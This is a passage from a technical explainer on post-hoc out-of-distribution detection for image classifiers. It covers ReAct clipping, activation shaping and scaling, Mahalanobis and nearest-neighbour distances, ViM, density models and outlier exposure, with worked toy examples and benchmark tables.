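MSP, ODIN, maximum logit and the energy score all rank input B as the most familiar of the five inputs to the invented network, because its one very large activation produces the largest logit. ReAct, short for "rectified activations", caps every activation before the final layer computes the logits.

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) was motivated by a pattern in the average activations of the 2,048 penultimate-layer units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet images, but varied much more for iNaturalist nature photographs that showed none of ImageNet's classes, with a few units rising far above their usual range. A few such units can produce a large logit by themselves, so the classifier appears confident about an image from a class it wasn't trained on.

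### The operation

ReAct has one setting besides the threshold, the upper limit c. It works as follows.

1. Run the classifier on ID images and collect their penultimate activations. Choose c so that p% of these values lie below it.
2. For a new image, replace each activation h_i with min(h_i, c).
3. Compute the logits again from the clipped activations, using the same final-layer weights.
4. Compute a score from the new logits, normally the energy score, and compare it with the threshold.

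The earlier layers run only once, so the extra computation is small. The system can still take its class prediction from the original logits, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

Clipping at c = 3 in the invented network lowers B's first activation from 5 to 3. This changes its logits from (10, 1, 1) to (6, 1, 1) and reduces its energy score from 10.00 to 6.01. No other input has an activation above 3, so A stays at 8.51 and a threshold of 8 rejects B. It also rejects C, which the energy score already separated from A. D is still accepted at 8.80 because its score comes from two activations of ordinary size, and E still ties with A.

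Clipping can also separate inputs that have identical logits, which is impossible with a score computed from the original logits alone. Activations of (4, 1.5, 1, 0.5) produce the same logits as A's, (8.5, 3.5, 2.5), but clipping lowers the energy score of this input to 6.57.

That helps only if the input with the larger activation is the novel one. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that such differences often interfere with detection. A ResNet-50 turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 logits, so the activations can change in many directions without affecting the logits. These changes can alter which activations are largest, so a method that edits large activations may treat two inputs with the same logits differently. Zöngür and colleagues removed the directions that barely affect the logits before editing the rest, and found that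 this improved detection of near-OOD images.

### Choosing the limit

Sun and colleagues tried seven values of p, using images of random noise as the OOD data for tuning. They chose p = 90, which was also the best value on the four real OOD sets:

| Percentile p | Limit c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy using the clipped activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
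| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

At p = 90, ReAct clips a tenth of all in-distribution (ID) activations, or about 205 units in an average ID image. Since this is more than a few extreme values, the method depends on changing out-of-distribution images more than ID ones.

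A limit that is too low removes the evidence for the correct class. If c were 0.5 in the invented network, A's activations would become (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Classes 1 and 2 would tie, and A would be indistinguishable from D.

Sun and colleagues also tried clipping at earlier layers, where it worked less well. Those layers respond to simple visual features that familiar and unfamiliar images share, so activations differ less between the two.

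### The original results

The ImageNet tests used four OOD sets from an existing benchmark, none of which shares a class with ImageNet. SUN and Places contain scenes. The figures are FPR95 for the ResNet-50:

| OOD inputs | MSP | ODIN | Energy score | ReAct with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.99% | 47.66% | 55.72% | 20.38% |
| SUN | 70.83% | 60.15% | 59.26% | 24.20% |
| Places | 73.99% | 67.89% | 64.92% | 33.85% |
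| Textures | 68.00% | 50.23% | 53.72% | 47.30% |
| Average | 66.95% | 56.48% | 58.41% | 31.43% |

On average, the share of OOD images accepted was 25 percentage points lower with ReAct than with ODIN, the best of the earlier scores, but it was only three points lower on Textures. On MobileNet-v2, a small network for mobile devices, ReAct accepted an average of 45.0% of OOD images and ODIN accepted 54.2%.

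Clipping also improved MSP and ODIN, although the size of the gain varied a lot. Each cell shows average FPR95 before and after clipping:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.7% → 53.8% | 80.7% → 75.5% | 67.0% → 58.3% |
| ODIN | 31.1% → 28.8% | 66.2% → 59.9% | 56.5% → 44.1% |
| Energy score | 35.6% → 32.9% | 71.9% → 59.6% | 58.4% → 31.4% |

The energy score improved most on ImageNet, probably because it depends on the overall size of the logits. In the invented network, clipping lowers B's energy score by 4 but its MSP only from 0.9998 to 0.987, just below A's 0.991. On CIFAR-10, every score improved by two to three points.

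### The skewed-activation model

Sun and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of one unit. For ID images, the activation is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and negative values are set to zero. For OOD images, the distribution has the same peak but a longer upper tail, because a few units have unusually high averages. They observed this skew on all four OOD sets but did not derive it.

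The average amount that clipping removes from an ID activation is

σφ(d) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(d)), where d = (c − μ)/σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.042. Doubling σ to 1 raises it to 0.198. Keeping σ at 0.5 but skewing the distribution so that 70% of it lies above the peak gives 0.137. Clipping therefore removes three to five times as much from an activation that is more variable or more skewed.

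The proof extends this result to the logits by assuming that the final-layer weights for each class have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues say this loses no generality, since adding a constant to every weight leaves the class probabilities unchanged. But doing so also adds a multiple of the total activation to every logit, which changes the energy score. The proof therefore doesn't fully cover an unmodified classifier scored by energy. In their experiments, ReAct worked without the condition and also improved detection when they enforced it.

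The model also describes only averages. A detector's errors depend on how much the two score distributions overlap, and that overlap can shrink even if their averages move closer together.

### Batch normalisation as a possible cause

The model takes the unusual activations for granted. Sun and colleagues suggest that they come from batch normalisation, which rescales a value z inside the network to

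γ(z − m)/√(v + ε) + β.

Here m and v are the mean and variance of z over the training images, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The network keeps using the same m and v after training. Suppose that, for one unit, z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ID images, with γ = 1 and β = 0. An ID image with z = 2.5 gets a normalised value of 1. An OOD image with z = 5 gets a normalised value of 6, far outside the range the later layers usually receive.

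To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues recomputed m and v from a batch containing only OOD images, and the activations of these images then looked as regular as those of ID images. Average AUROC over the four OOD sets rose from 86.2% for the plain energy score to 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct. This result shows that mismatched statistics can cause the spikes in this network. They call the method an oracle because someone must sort the OOD images into a separate batch before the detector sees them, so it isn't a usable detector.

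Sun and colleagues also found more erratic activations on OOD images in a network with group normalisation, which rescales each image's values by their own statistics, and in one with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights. ReAct cut average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation. Neither network stores activation statistics from the training set, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause. Sun and colleagues suggest more generally that every network adapts to its training data and may respond abnormally to anything else.

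### Pruning and rescaling

Later methods edit the activations in different ways and usually apply the energy score afterwards. ASH, short for "activation shaping", removes small activations instead of limiting large ones. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced it in three versions. All three set an image's activations to zero if they fall below a chosen percentile of that same image's activations. ASH-P leaves the surviving activations alone, ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where

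r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the surviving activations).

SCALE keeps the factor exp(r) but applies it to every activation and removes none. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) introduced it after concluding that scaling made ASH work and pruning hurt it. If no activation is negative, r is at least 1. It is close to 1 when a few large activations make up nearly the whole sum, and higher when the activation is spread over many units.

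Suppose only each image's largest activation counts as large in the invented network. Then r is 6/3 = 2 for A and 6/5 = 1.2 for B. SCALE multiplies A's activations by 7.4 and B's by 3.3, so A's score rises well above B's. Like ReAct, SCALE penalises an image whose score depends on a few very strong units, but it compares them with the image's other activations instead of with a fixed limit. Neither ASH nor SCALE needs ID data to compute its edit.

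*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) edits the final layer's weights. It ranks them by how much they contribute to the output and uses only the most important ones to compute the score. Many small contributions from unimportant units add noise to the logits, and Sun and Li prove that removing them reduces the variance of the output on OOD inputs.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, ran these methods again on several ImageNet classifiers. Average FPR95 over four OOD sets was:

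| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 57.5% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| ReAct | 30.8% | 48.9% | 36.0% |
| DICE | 35.7% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
| ReAct and DICE | 25.4% | 31.1% | 29.3% |
| ASH | 22.8% | 38.7% | 30.3% |
| SCALE | 21.9% | 34.3% | 28.1% |

ReAct's results on the ResNet-50 closely match the original results. Combining ReAct and DICE works better than either method alone on all three networks, so the two methods appear to correct partly different errors.

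Hassan and colleagues' method, Catalyst, uses information from just before the penultimate activations. In these networks, each activation is the average of a grid of values covering different parts of the image, and averaging can hide a strong response in one small area. Catalyst computes a statistic for each grid, such as its maximum or standard deviation, clips the results, adds them up and multiplies the detector's score by the total. Combined with ReAct on the ResNet-50, it reached an FPR95 of 17.6% using the maximum and 17.0% using the average. The average is the ordinary activation, so the improvement on this network came from multiplying by the total activation, not from the detail that averaging hides. The maximum did help on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where it gave an FPR95 of 13.2%, compared with 19.9% for the average. When the novel images came from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD test,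 Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE.

Limiting large activations and deleting small ones both help, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It looks for the edit that makes the ID and OOD distributions of an activation as different as possible while discarding information that doesn't help to separate them. Clipping large values suits noisier OOD data, which requires discarding more information, and removing small values suits OOD distributions with heavier tails. If this holds, no single edit is best for every kind of novel input. For tractability, however, the analysis treats activations as independent of one another, which real activations are not.

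The case for SCALE over ASH also depends on the data. SCALE's analysis assumes that the ratio of mean activation to standard deviation is higher for ID images than for OOD ones. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the opposite in three of four standard benchmarks. For those three, the theory favours pruning for many choices of percentile. In practice the two methods performed similarly. ASH-S had the higher AUROC on two of the four benchmarks, by about 0.2 points each, and SCALE had the higher AUROC on the other two, by 0.7 and 2.3 points.

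### Replacing the activations with a reference profile

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), has no limit or percentile to choose. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the activations of each ID image from largest to smallest. Average the largest values over all images, then the second largest, and so on. The resulting list is the reference profile.
2. For a new image, replace its largest activation with the first number in the profile, its second largest with the second number, and so on. Each new value goes to the unit whose old value it replaces.
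3. Compute the logits and the energy score from the new activations.

After this step, every image has the same set of activation values, and only their order across the units differs. Doubling all of an image's activations would not change its RAS score.

The table compares three edits on the invented network. The reference profile is A's activations in descending order (3, 2.5, 0.5, 0), and RAS breaks ties in favour of the earlier unit.

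| Input | Energy score | ReAct, c = 3 | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 8.51 | 8.51 | 62.8 | 8.51 |
| B, one outsized activation | 10.00 | 6.01 | 33.2 | 6.32 |
| C, weakly activated | 6.01 | 6.01 | 19.3 | 6.32 |
| D, ambiguous | 8.80 | 8.80 | 146.9 | 6.82 |
| E, same activations as A | 8.51 | 8.51 | 62.8 | 8.51 |

SCALE makes D look far more familiar than A because D has three activations of similar size, which gives it a high r. RAS catches B, C and D, but the example makes it look better than it is. A is the only familiar input here, so the profile fits A perfectly, whereas RAS would also change the activations of most real ID images. None of the edits can separate E from A.

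RAS also provides evidence about why editing activations works. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it slightly narrowed the gap between the average energy scores of ID and OOD images, from 4.85 to 4.39. It also reduced the standard deviation of the scores, from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images. AUROC still rose by 2.9 points, so the smaller spread must have more than made up for the narrower gap.

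Guglielmo and Masana then tried lowering only the activations above the profile, which is the version most like ReAct. The average energy score fell by 0.99 on ID images and by 0.47 on OOD ones, yet AUROC improved by 2.0 points. Raising only the activations below the profile improved AUROC by 2.2 points. The theory behind ReAct attributes its success to lowering OOD scores more than ID scores, but these results show that an edit can help without doing so.

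The observation that inspired ReAct does not hold for every network either. Guglielmo and Masana found that the largest activations were larger for OOD images than for ID images on the ImageNet ResNet-50, but smaller on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on 200 ImageNet classes generally followed the CIFAR-10 pattern. Consistent with this difference, ReAct raised AUROC by 3.1 points on the ResNet-50, but by only 0.4 points on the CIFAR-100 network and 0.6 points on the 200-class ImageNet network, and lowered it by 0.7 points on the CIFAR-10 network.

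### Networks with negative activations

In a ResNet, ReLU units ensure that no penultimate activation is negative. Many newer networks have no ReLU at that point. Eight of the ten highly accurate ImageNet classifiers that Guglielmo and Masana list can have negative penultimate activations. These include vision transformers such as ViT and Swin, as well as ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network.

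Negative values break the ratio r that ASH-S and SCALE use, because they cancel positive ones in the sum. Suppose the two largest of four activations count as large:

| Input | Activations | Sum of all | Sum of two largest | r | r from absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, evenly spread | (3, 2, −2.5, −1.5) | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.64 |
| Novel, concentrated | (6, 1, −0.5, −0.5) | 6 | 7 | 0.86 | 1.14 |

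The familiar input has the lower r, though it should have the higher one. SCALE multiplies its activations by 1.22 and those of the novel input by 2.36. If the familiar input's last activation were −3.5 instead of −1.5, r would be −0.2 and SCALE would shrink the activations. In *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) measured r on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B and found that it no longer separated ID from OOD images and was sometimes higher for the OOD ones.

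Another problem with ASH is that all three versions delete the most negative activations first, even though a strongly negative activation can be important evidence for a class whose weight for that unit is also negative.

ReAct has no such ratio, and min(h, c) works the same way whatever the sign of the other activations. But it caps activations only from above, so it leaves an activation of −6 unchanged, even though with a negative weight this adds as much to a logit as an activation of 6 with a positive weight of the same size. Kim and colleagues found that OOD images had more extreme activations than ID images in both directions on several of these networks. The plots in *CORE* show no clear difference between ID and OOD activations on a ViT, which would make clipping less effective.

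In three sets of measurements from 2026, ReAct performs better than ASH and SCALE. The measurements are easiest to compare by AUROC because the FPR95 figures seem to follow different conventions. For the energy score on a ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report an FPR95 of 50.5% and Kim and colleagues report 64.9%, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.3 points. These are Guglielmo and Masana's AUROCs on ImageNet, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets. They tuned every method except the energy score and RAS on held-out OOD data.

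| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.0% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| DICE | 83.8% | 58.1% | 75.5% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

ASH-S and SCALE are the best methods on the ResNet-50, but on the ViT both are worse than the energy score with unedited activations. ASH-S has an AUROC of 22.7% on the ViT, which means it usually ranks a novel image as more familiar than an image from the training distribution.

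*AdaSCALE* (2025), another method in the same comparison, did better than SCALE on all three networks. It adjusts the amount of scaling to an estimate of how unfamiliar each image is. To make this estimate, it alters the image slightly and measures how much the activations shift, since the largest activations tend to shift more in OOD images. One version reached 91.6% on the ResNet-50, 85.8% on ConvNeXt-B and 82.4% on the ViT. Like ODIN, AdaSCALE needs a backward pass for every image, whereas RAS added about 6% to the running time of the energy score in a test on a ResNet-18.

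Kim and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks, and ReAct improved on the energy score in nine of them. The exception was DeiT3-B, a transformer on which AUROC fell from 77.7% to 74.7%. However, the energy score is a weak baseline on many of these networks. On transformers, ReAct's clipping often recovers much of the energy score's shortfall against MSP without outperforming MSP. MSP had a higher AUROC than ReAct on four of the ten networks, including ViT-B/16 (80.6% against 78.7%) and DeiT3-B (83.0% against 74.7%).

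The third set of measurements, in *CORE*, suggests that knowing the architecture is not enough to predict how well SCALE will do. On a ViT-B/16, AUROC was 79.3% for the energy score, 81.8% for ReAct, 71.0% for SCALE and 36.8% for ASH. On a Swin-B, ReAct again came first with 86.7%, but SCALE reached 85.0%, slightly above the energy score's 84.0%. Kim and colleagues obtained only 63.6% for SCALE and 64.2% for the energy score on a Swin-B. The two Swin-B tests used different OOD sets and apparently different trained copies of the network.

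Kim and colleagues fix SCALE by computing r from absolute values, as in the last column of the small example. This raised its AUROC from 68.3% to 81.6% on the ViT and from 63.6% to 77.5% on Swin-B. They then lower r when the evidence for the predicted class is inconsistent. Each activation times its weight is a contribution that raises or lowers the top logit. The penalty is proportional to the share of the total, by absolute size, that comes from negative contributions. For contributions of +10 and −4, this share is 4/14, or 29%. It tended to be higher for OOD images on every network they plotted.

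With both changes, the method reached an AUROC of 82.9% on the ViT and 83.3% on Swin-B without using any training data. It did less well on CIFAR-100, where several of the older scores beat it. On the ViT, it also trailed a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training classes. That detector reached 86.8% on the ViT but only 66.6% on the ResNet-50, where the edited activations reached 90.7%.

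## Other families: distances, densities and training with outliers

Unlike the scores covered so far, the Mahalanobis detector uses only the penultimate activations h, not the logits. Other detectors estimate the probability density of the images themselves, or retrain the classifier to make unfamiliar images easier to detect.

### Mahalanobis distance

The score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It takes two steps to set up. First, average the activations of the training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c. Then compute one covariance matrix for all classes together:

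Σ = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all N training images and y_i is the class of image i. The score of a new image is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The inverse covariance measures the deviation in each direction in units of that direction's usual variation. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction with variance 4, but 16 in a direction with variance 0.25.

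The method assumes that the activations of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues argue for this from the form of the softmax. Apart from a constant, the log density of class c at h is

μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h.

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore produce softmax probabilities, but so do many other distributions, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues say only that they "might" be.

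They also found that picking the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the softmax. Salehi and colleagues take this as support for the assumption, but it is fairly weak support because the detector also depends on the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels when distances are compared to choose a class.

For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers as the OOD images, the original results were:

| Score | FPR95 |
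|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis, with an ODIN-style change to the image | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, combined over several layers | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis, with both | 3.6% |

The distance alone did worse than ODIN. Most of the success came from the two additions, and both needed tuning on images from the OOD dataset under test. When Lee and colleagues tuned on adversarially altered training-class images instead, FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. With a CIFAR-100 ResNet, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%, still better than MSP's 79.7%.

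Results also swing widely with the kind of OOD image. Liu and colleagues computed the distance on the penultimate activations of the classifiers they used to test the energy score. These are some of their FPR95 figures:

| Known classes | OOD images | Energy score | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 52.8% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 scenes | 40.1% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes, resized | 79.5% | 21.2% |
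| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes, cropped | 35.3% | 91.2% |

The last two rows use the same collection of scenes, prepared in two ways. A detector that goes from 21% to 91% between them is probably responding to resizing artefacts more than to the scenes.

### When the Gaussian assumption fails

A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs. A SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD set, while a ViT with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors.

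If 1,024 features were Gaussian, the length of the feature vector would vary little from image to image, because the variation in so many directions averages out. The lengths behaved roughly this way on the ViT but varied much more on the SwinV2, both between classes and within them. Images with short feature vectors received small distances whether they were familiar or not, and many OOD images had short vectors. This also explains the failure on black or single-colour images, which barely activate the network and so have short vectors that look familiar.

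To remedy this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. They found consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models, and a ConvNeXtV2-L reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO. On the SwinV2, the covariances of the separate classes also moved closer to the shared one, and a measure of the mismatch fell from 0.26 to 0.12. On the ViT, that measure stayed at 0.05.

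### The relative version

A second weakness appears even when the assumption holds. The squared distance is a sum over directions, and for a familiar image each direction contributes 1 on average, however much it varies. Suppose there are 2,048 directions and a new class differs from the known ones in only 20 of them, where each contributes 4 on average instead of 1. Its total is then 60 higher on average, but the total for familiar images has a standard deviation of 64, so the two sets of totals overlap heavily. AUROC would be about 74%, compared with over 99% if the detector used only those 20 directions.

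Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found something similar in a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The two sets of images differed in the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked alike in the rest. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance:

RMD_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − (h − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0),

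where μ_0 and Σ_0 are the mean and covariance of all the training activations, with class labels ignored. The score is again the negative of the smallest value over the classes. In a direction where all the class means agree, the two terms are nearly equal and cancel, which leaves the directions that distinguish the known classes.

The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD tests:

| Network | Known data | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
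|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Small convolutional network | Genome sequences | New genome classes | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| ViT, pretrained and then fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| ViT, pretrained and then fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

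The subtraction helped the networks trained from scratch and slightly hurt the fine-tuned ViT. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. On the genome data, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% at the end, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

Subtracting the background assumes that whatever separates known classes from each other also separates them from new ones. In the invented network, input C lacks the fourth activation, which every known class shares. This increases C's plain distance, but the subtraction cancels the increase, so C and A have the same relative distance.

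No choice of directions suits every kind of novel image. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images themselves to select the most useful directions, AUROC for the plain distance on four ImageNet networks rose by more than 10 points on average. But with a small ViT, the directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on two others. The relative distance uses only training data, so it can't be tailored to each OOD set in this way.

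Another fix, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), adjusts the covariance for each new image. On near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18, it raised the average AUROC of the plain distance from 68.8% to 79.8%.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector drops the Gaussian assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1, finds the k training vectors closest to the new image's vector, and uses the negative distance to the k-th as the score. The vectors of a class can therefore form any shape, including several separate clusters. The method assumes only that the vectors of familiar images lie where training vectors are dense.

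A nearest-neighbor detector has to keep the training features. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, with 2,048 features each, these take up about 10 GB in 32-bit numbers. The class means and covariance that the Mahalanobis distance needs take up about 25 MB.

KNN's results depend strongly on the benchmark. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 90.64% for KNN with CIFAR-10 and 71.10% with the thousand classes of ImageNet, where MSP reached 76.0%. A likely reason is that a thousand varied classes fill much more of the feature space than ten do, so an image of a new class is more likely to land close to some training image. The near-OOD images in the ImageNet test are also harder, because Zhang and colleagues chose those sets for their difficulty. They also conclude that no detector is best on every dataset.

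ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines a distance with the logits. Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to recover information that the final layer discards.

1. Find the main directions in which the training features vary.
2. For a new image, take the residual r, the part of h that lies outside those directions.
3. Multiply the length of r by a constant α, chosen so that the result matches the size of a typical largest logit on the training images. This is the virtual logit, and it acts as the logit of an extra "none of these" class.
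4. Compute the softmax probability of the extra class. Ranking images by it is the same as ranking them by the energy score minus α‖r‖.

The invented network shows what the residual adds. Its final layer turns four activations into three logits, so the activations can change in one direction, (1, 1, 1, −2), without affecting any logit. Suppose training features vary least in that direction, so ViM takes it as the residual, and that A is a typical familiar image, which makes α 15. For the Mahalanobis distance, suppose A's activations are the mean of class 1, swapping the first two gives the mean of class 2, the mean of class 3 is further from all five inputs, and the variance is 0.5 in every direction.

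| Input | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Energy score | Length of residual | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 0 | 8.5 | 0.57 | 0.0 |
| B, one outsized activation | 21.0 | 10.0 | 2.27 | −24.0 |
| C, weakly activated | 12.5 | 6.0 | 1.32 | −13.8 |
| D, ambiguous | 10.7 | 8.8 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
| E, same activations as A | 0 | 8.5 | 0.57 | 0.0 |

With four Gaussian activations, a cut-off of 9.5 on the squared distance accepts about 95% of familiar inputs and flags B, C and D. ViM easily detects B and C but rates D as more familiar than A, because D's residual is small and its energy score is high. Putting A at the centre of its class makes the distance look better than it would on real data, where familiar images are scattered around the mean. E again ties with A on both scores.

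On real networks, Li and colleagues found that ViM did not consistently beat either MSP or the Mahalanobis distance. Neither did a simpler hybrid that adds these two scores after putting them on a common scale. The hybrid helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on two other OOD sets.

### Density models

A generative model learns a density p(x) over images from the training set, usually without labels. A detector can flag images with low density, but this works only if unfamiliar images have lower density than familiar ones, which can be false even when the model fits the training data perfectly.

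Li and colleagues show why with single numbers instead of images. ID inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The best possible score ranks inputs by the ratio of the two densities,

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) = exp(2x − 2),

so a detector should flag large values of x and accept small ones. The true ID density instead ranks inputs by their distance from 0. It treats x = −3 as very unfamiliar, although −3 is far more likely to be an ID input than an OOD one.

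Now let the model be a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a varying mean μ. The misfit in this table is μ²/2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ID distribution. The last column adds a second OOD distribution on the other side of the ID data.

| Model mean μ | Misfit | AUROC, OOD inputs around 2 | AUROC, OOD inputs around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
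| −3 | 4.5 | 92.1% | 8.1% |

For OOD inputs around 2, detection keeps improving as the model's mean moves toward minus infinity, even though the model gets worse. The same change ruins the detector for OOD inputs around −2. The better direction therefore depends on the OOD inputs and can't be determined from the density of the training data.

Density also depends on how the inputs are represented. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. Squaring each value keeps the same information, yet the density of the squares is highest near 0. A density score would now rate small values as more in-distribution than large ones. The ratio of two densities stays the same, because the change multiplies both by the same factor.

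In many dimensions, the region where density is highest can contain almost none of the probability. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. If they were independent standard normal variables, the density would be highest where all of them are 0, but nearly every draw would lie about 55 units from that point, with a log density about 1,536 lower. Inputs very close to that point would look nothing like the training data, yet the exact density would rank them above almost all of it. Some detectors therefore test whether an input's density is typical of training data instead of whether it is high. Li and colleagues object that typicality can be defined in several ways, which can behave very differently, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

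Real models fail in the same way. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) tested PixelCNN++, a generative model of pixel values, trained on CIFAR-10. Its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise perfectly (AUROC 100%). The AUROC was 53.0% on CIFAR-100, barely above chance, and 7.1% on house numbers. The model therefore assigned a house number a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image about 93% of the time.

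They also prove a result that explains the success on noise. Uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere, so dividing p(x) by it leaves p(x) unchanged. The true density is therefore the ideal score for distinguishing training images from uniform noise, but there is no reason to expect it to distinguish them well from photographs of something else.

A natural response is to divide by a second density that describes unfamiliar images. To get this density, Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a second generative model on randomly altered training images. They reported an AUROC of 93.1% on house numbers, but Bitterwolf and colleagues got 12.6% when they ran the published code with the published settings.

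Better generative models have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows of several sizes on faces, and the ones that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They also found that a diffusion transformer's loss failed to detect OOD images. Finally, they tested the Mahalanobis distance, which amounts to a density model of the features with one Gaussian per class. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance on a ResNet-50 with a matrix that treats all directions alike, OOD detection steadily improved even though the fit to ID features got steadily worse.

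### Training on examples of unfamiliar images

If a detector needs to know something about the OOD inputs, it can learn from examples. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, trains the classifier on a large, varied collection of unrelated photographs as well as on the labelled images. It resembles the noise training of Hein and colleagues, with real pictures in place of noise. The loss is

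L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + α E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)],

where E_in is an average over the training images, E_out is an average over the outliers and α sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when all K classes have equal probability, so the network learns to be unsure about outliers. MSP then serves as the score.

Liu and colleagues' alternative acts on the energy E(x), the negative of the energy score. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

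L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ { E_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x))²] }.

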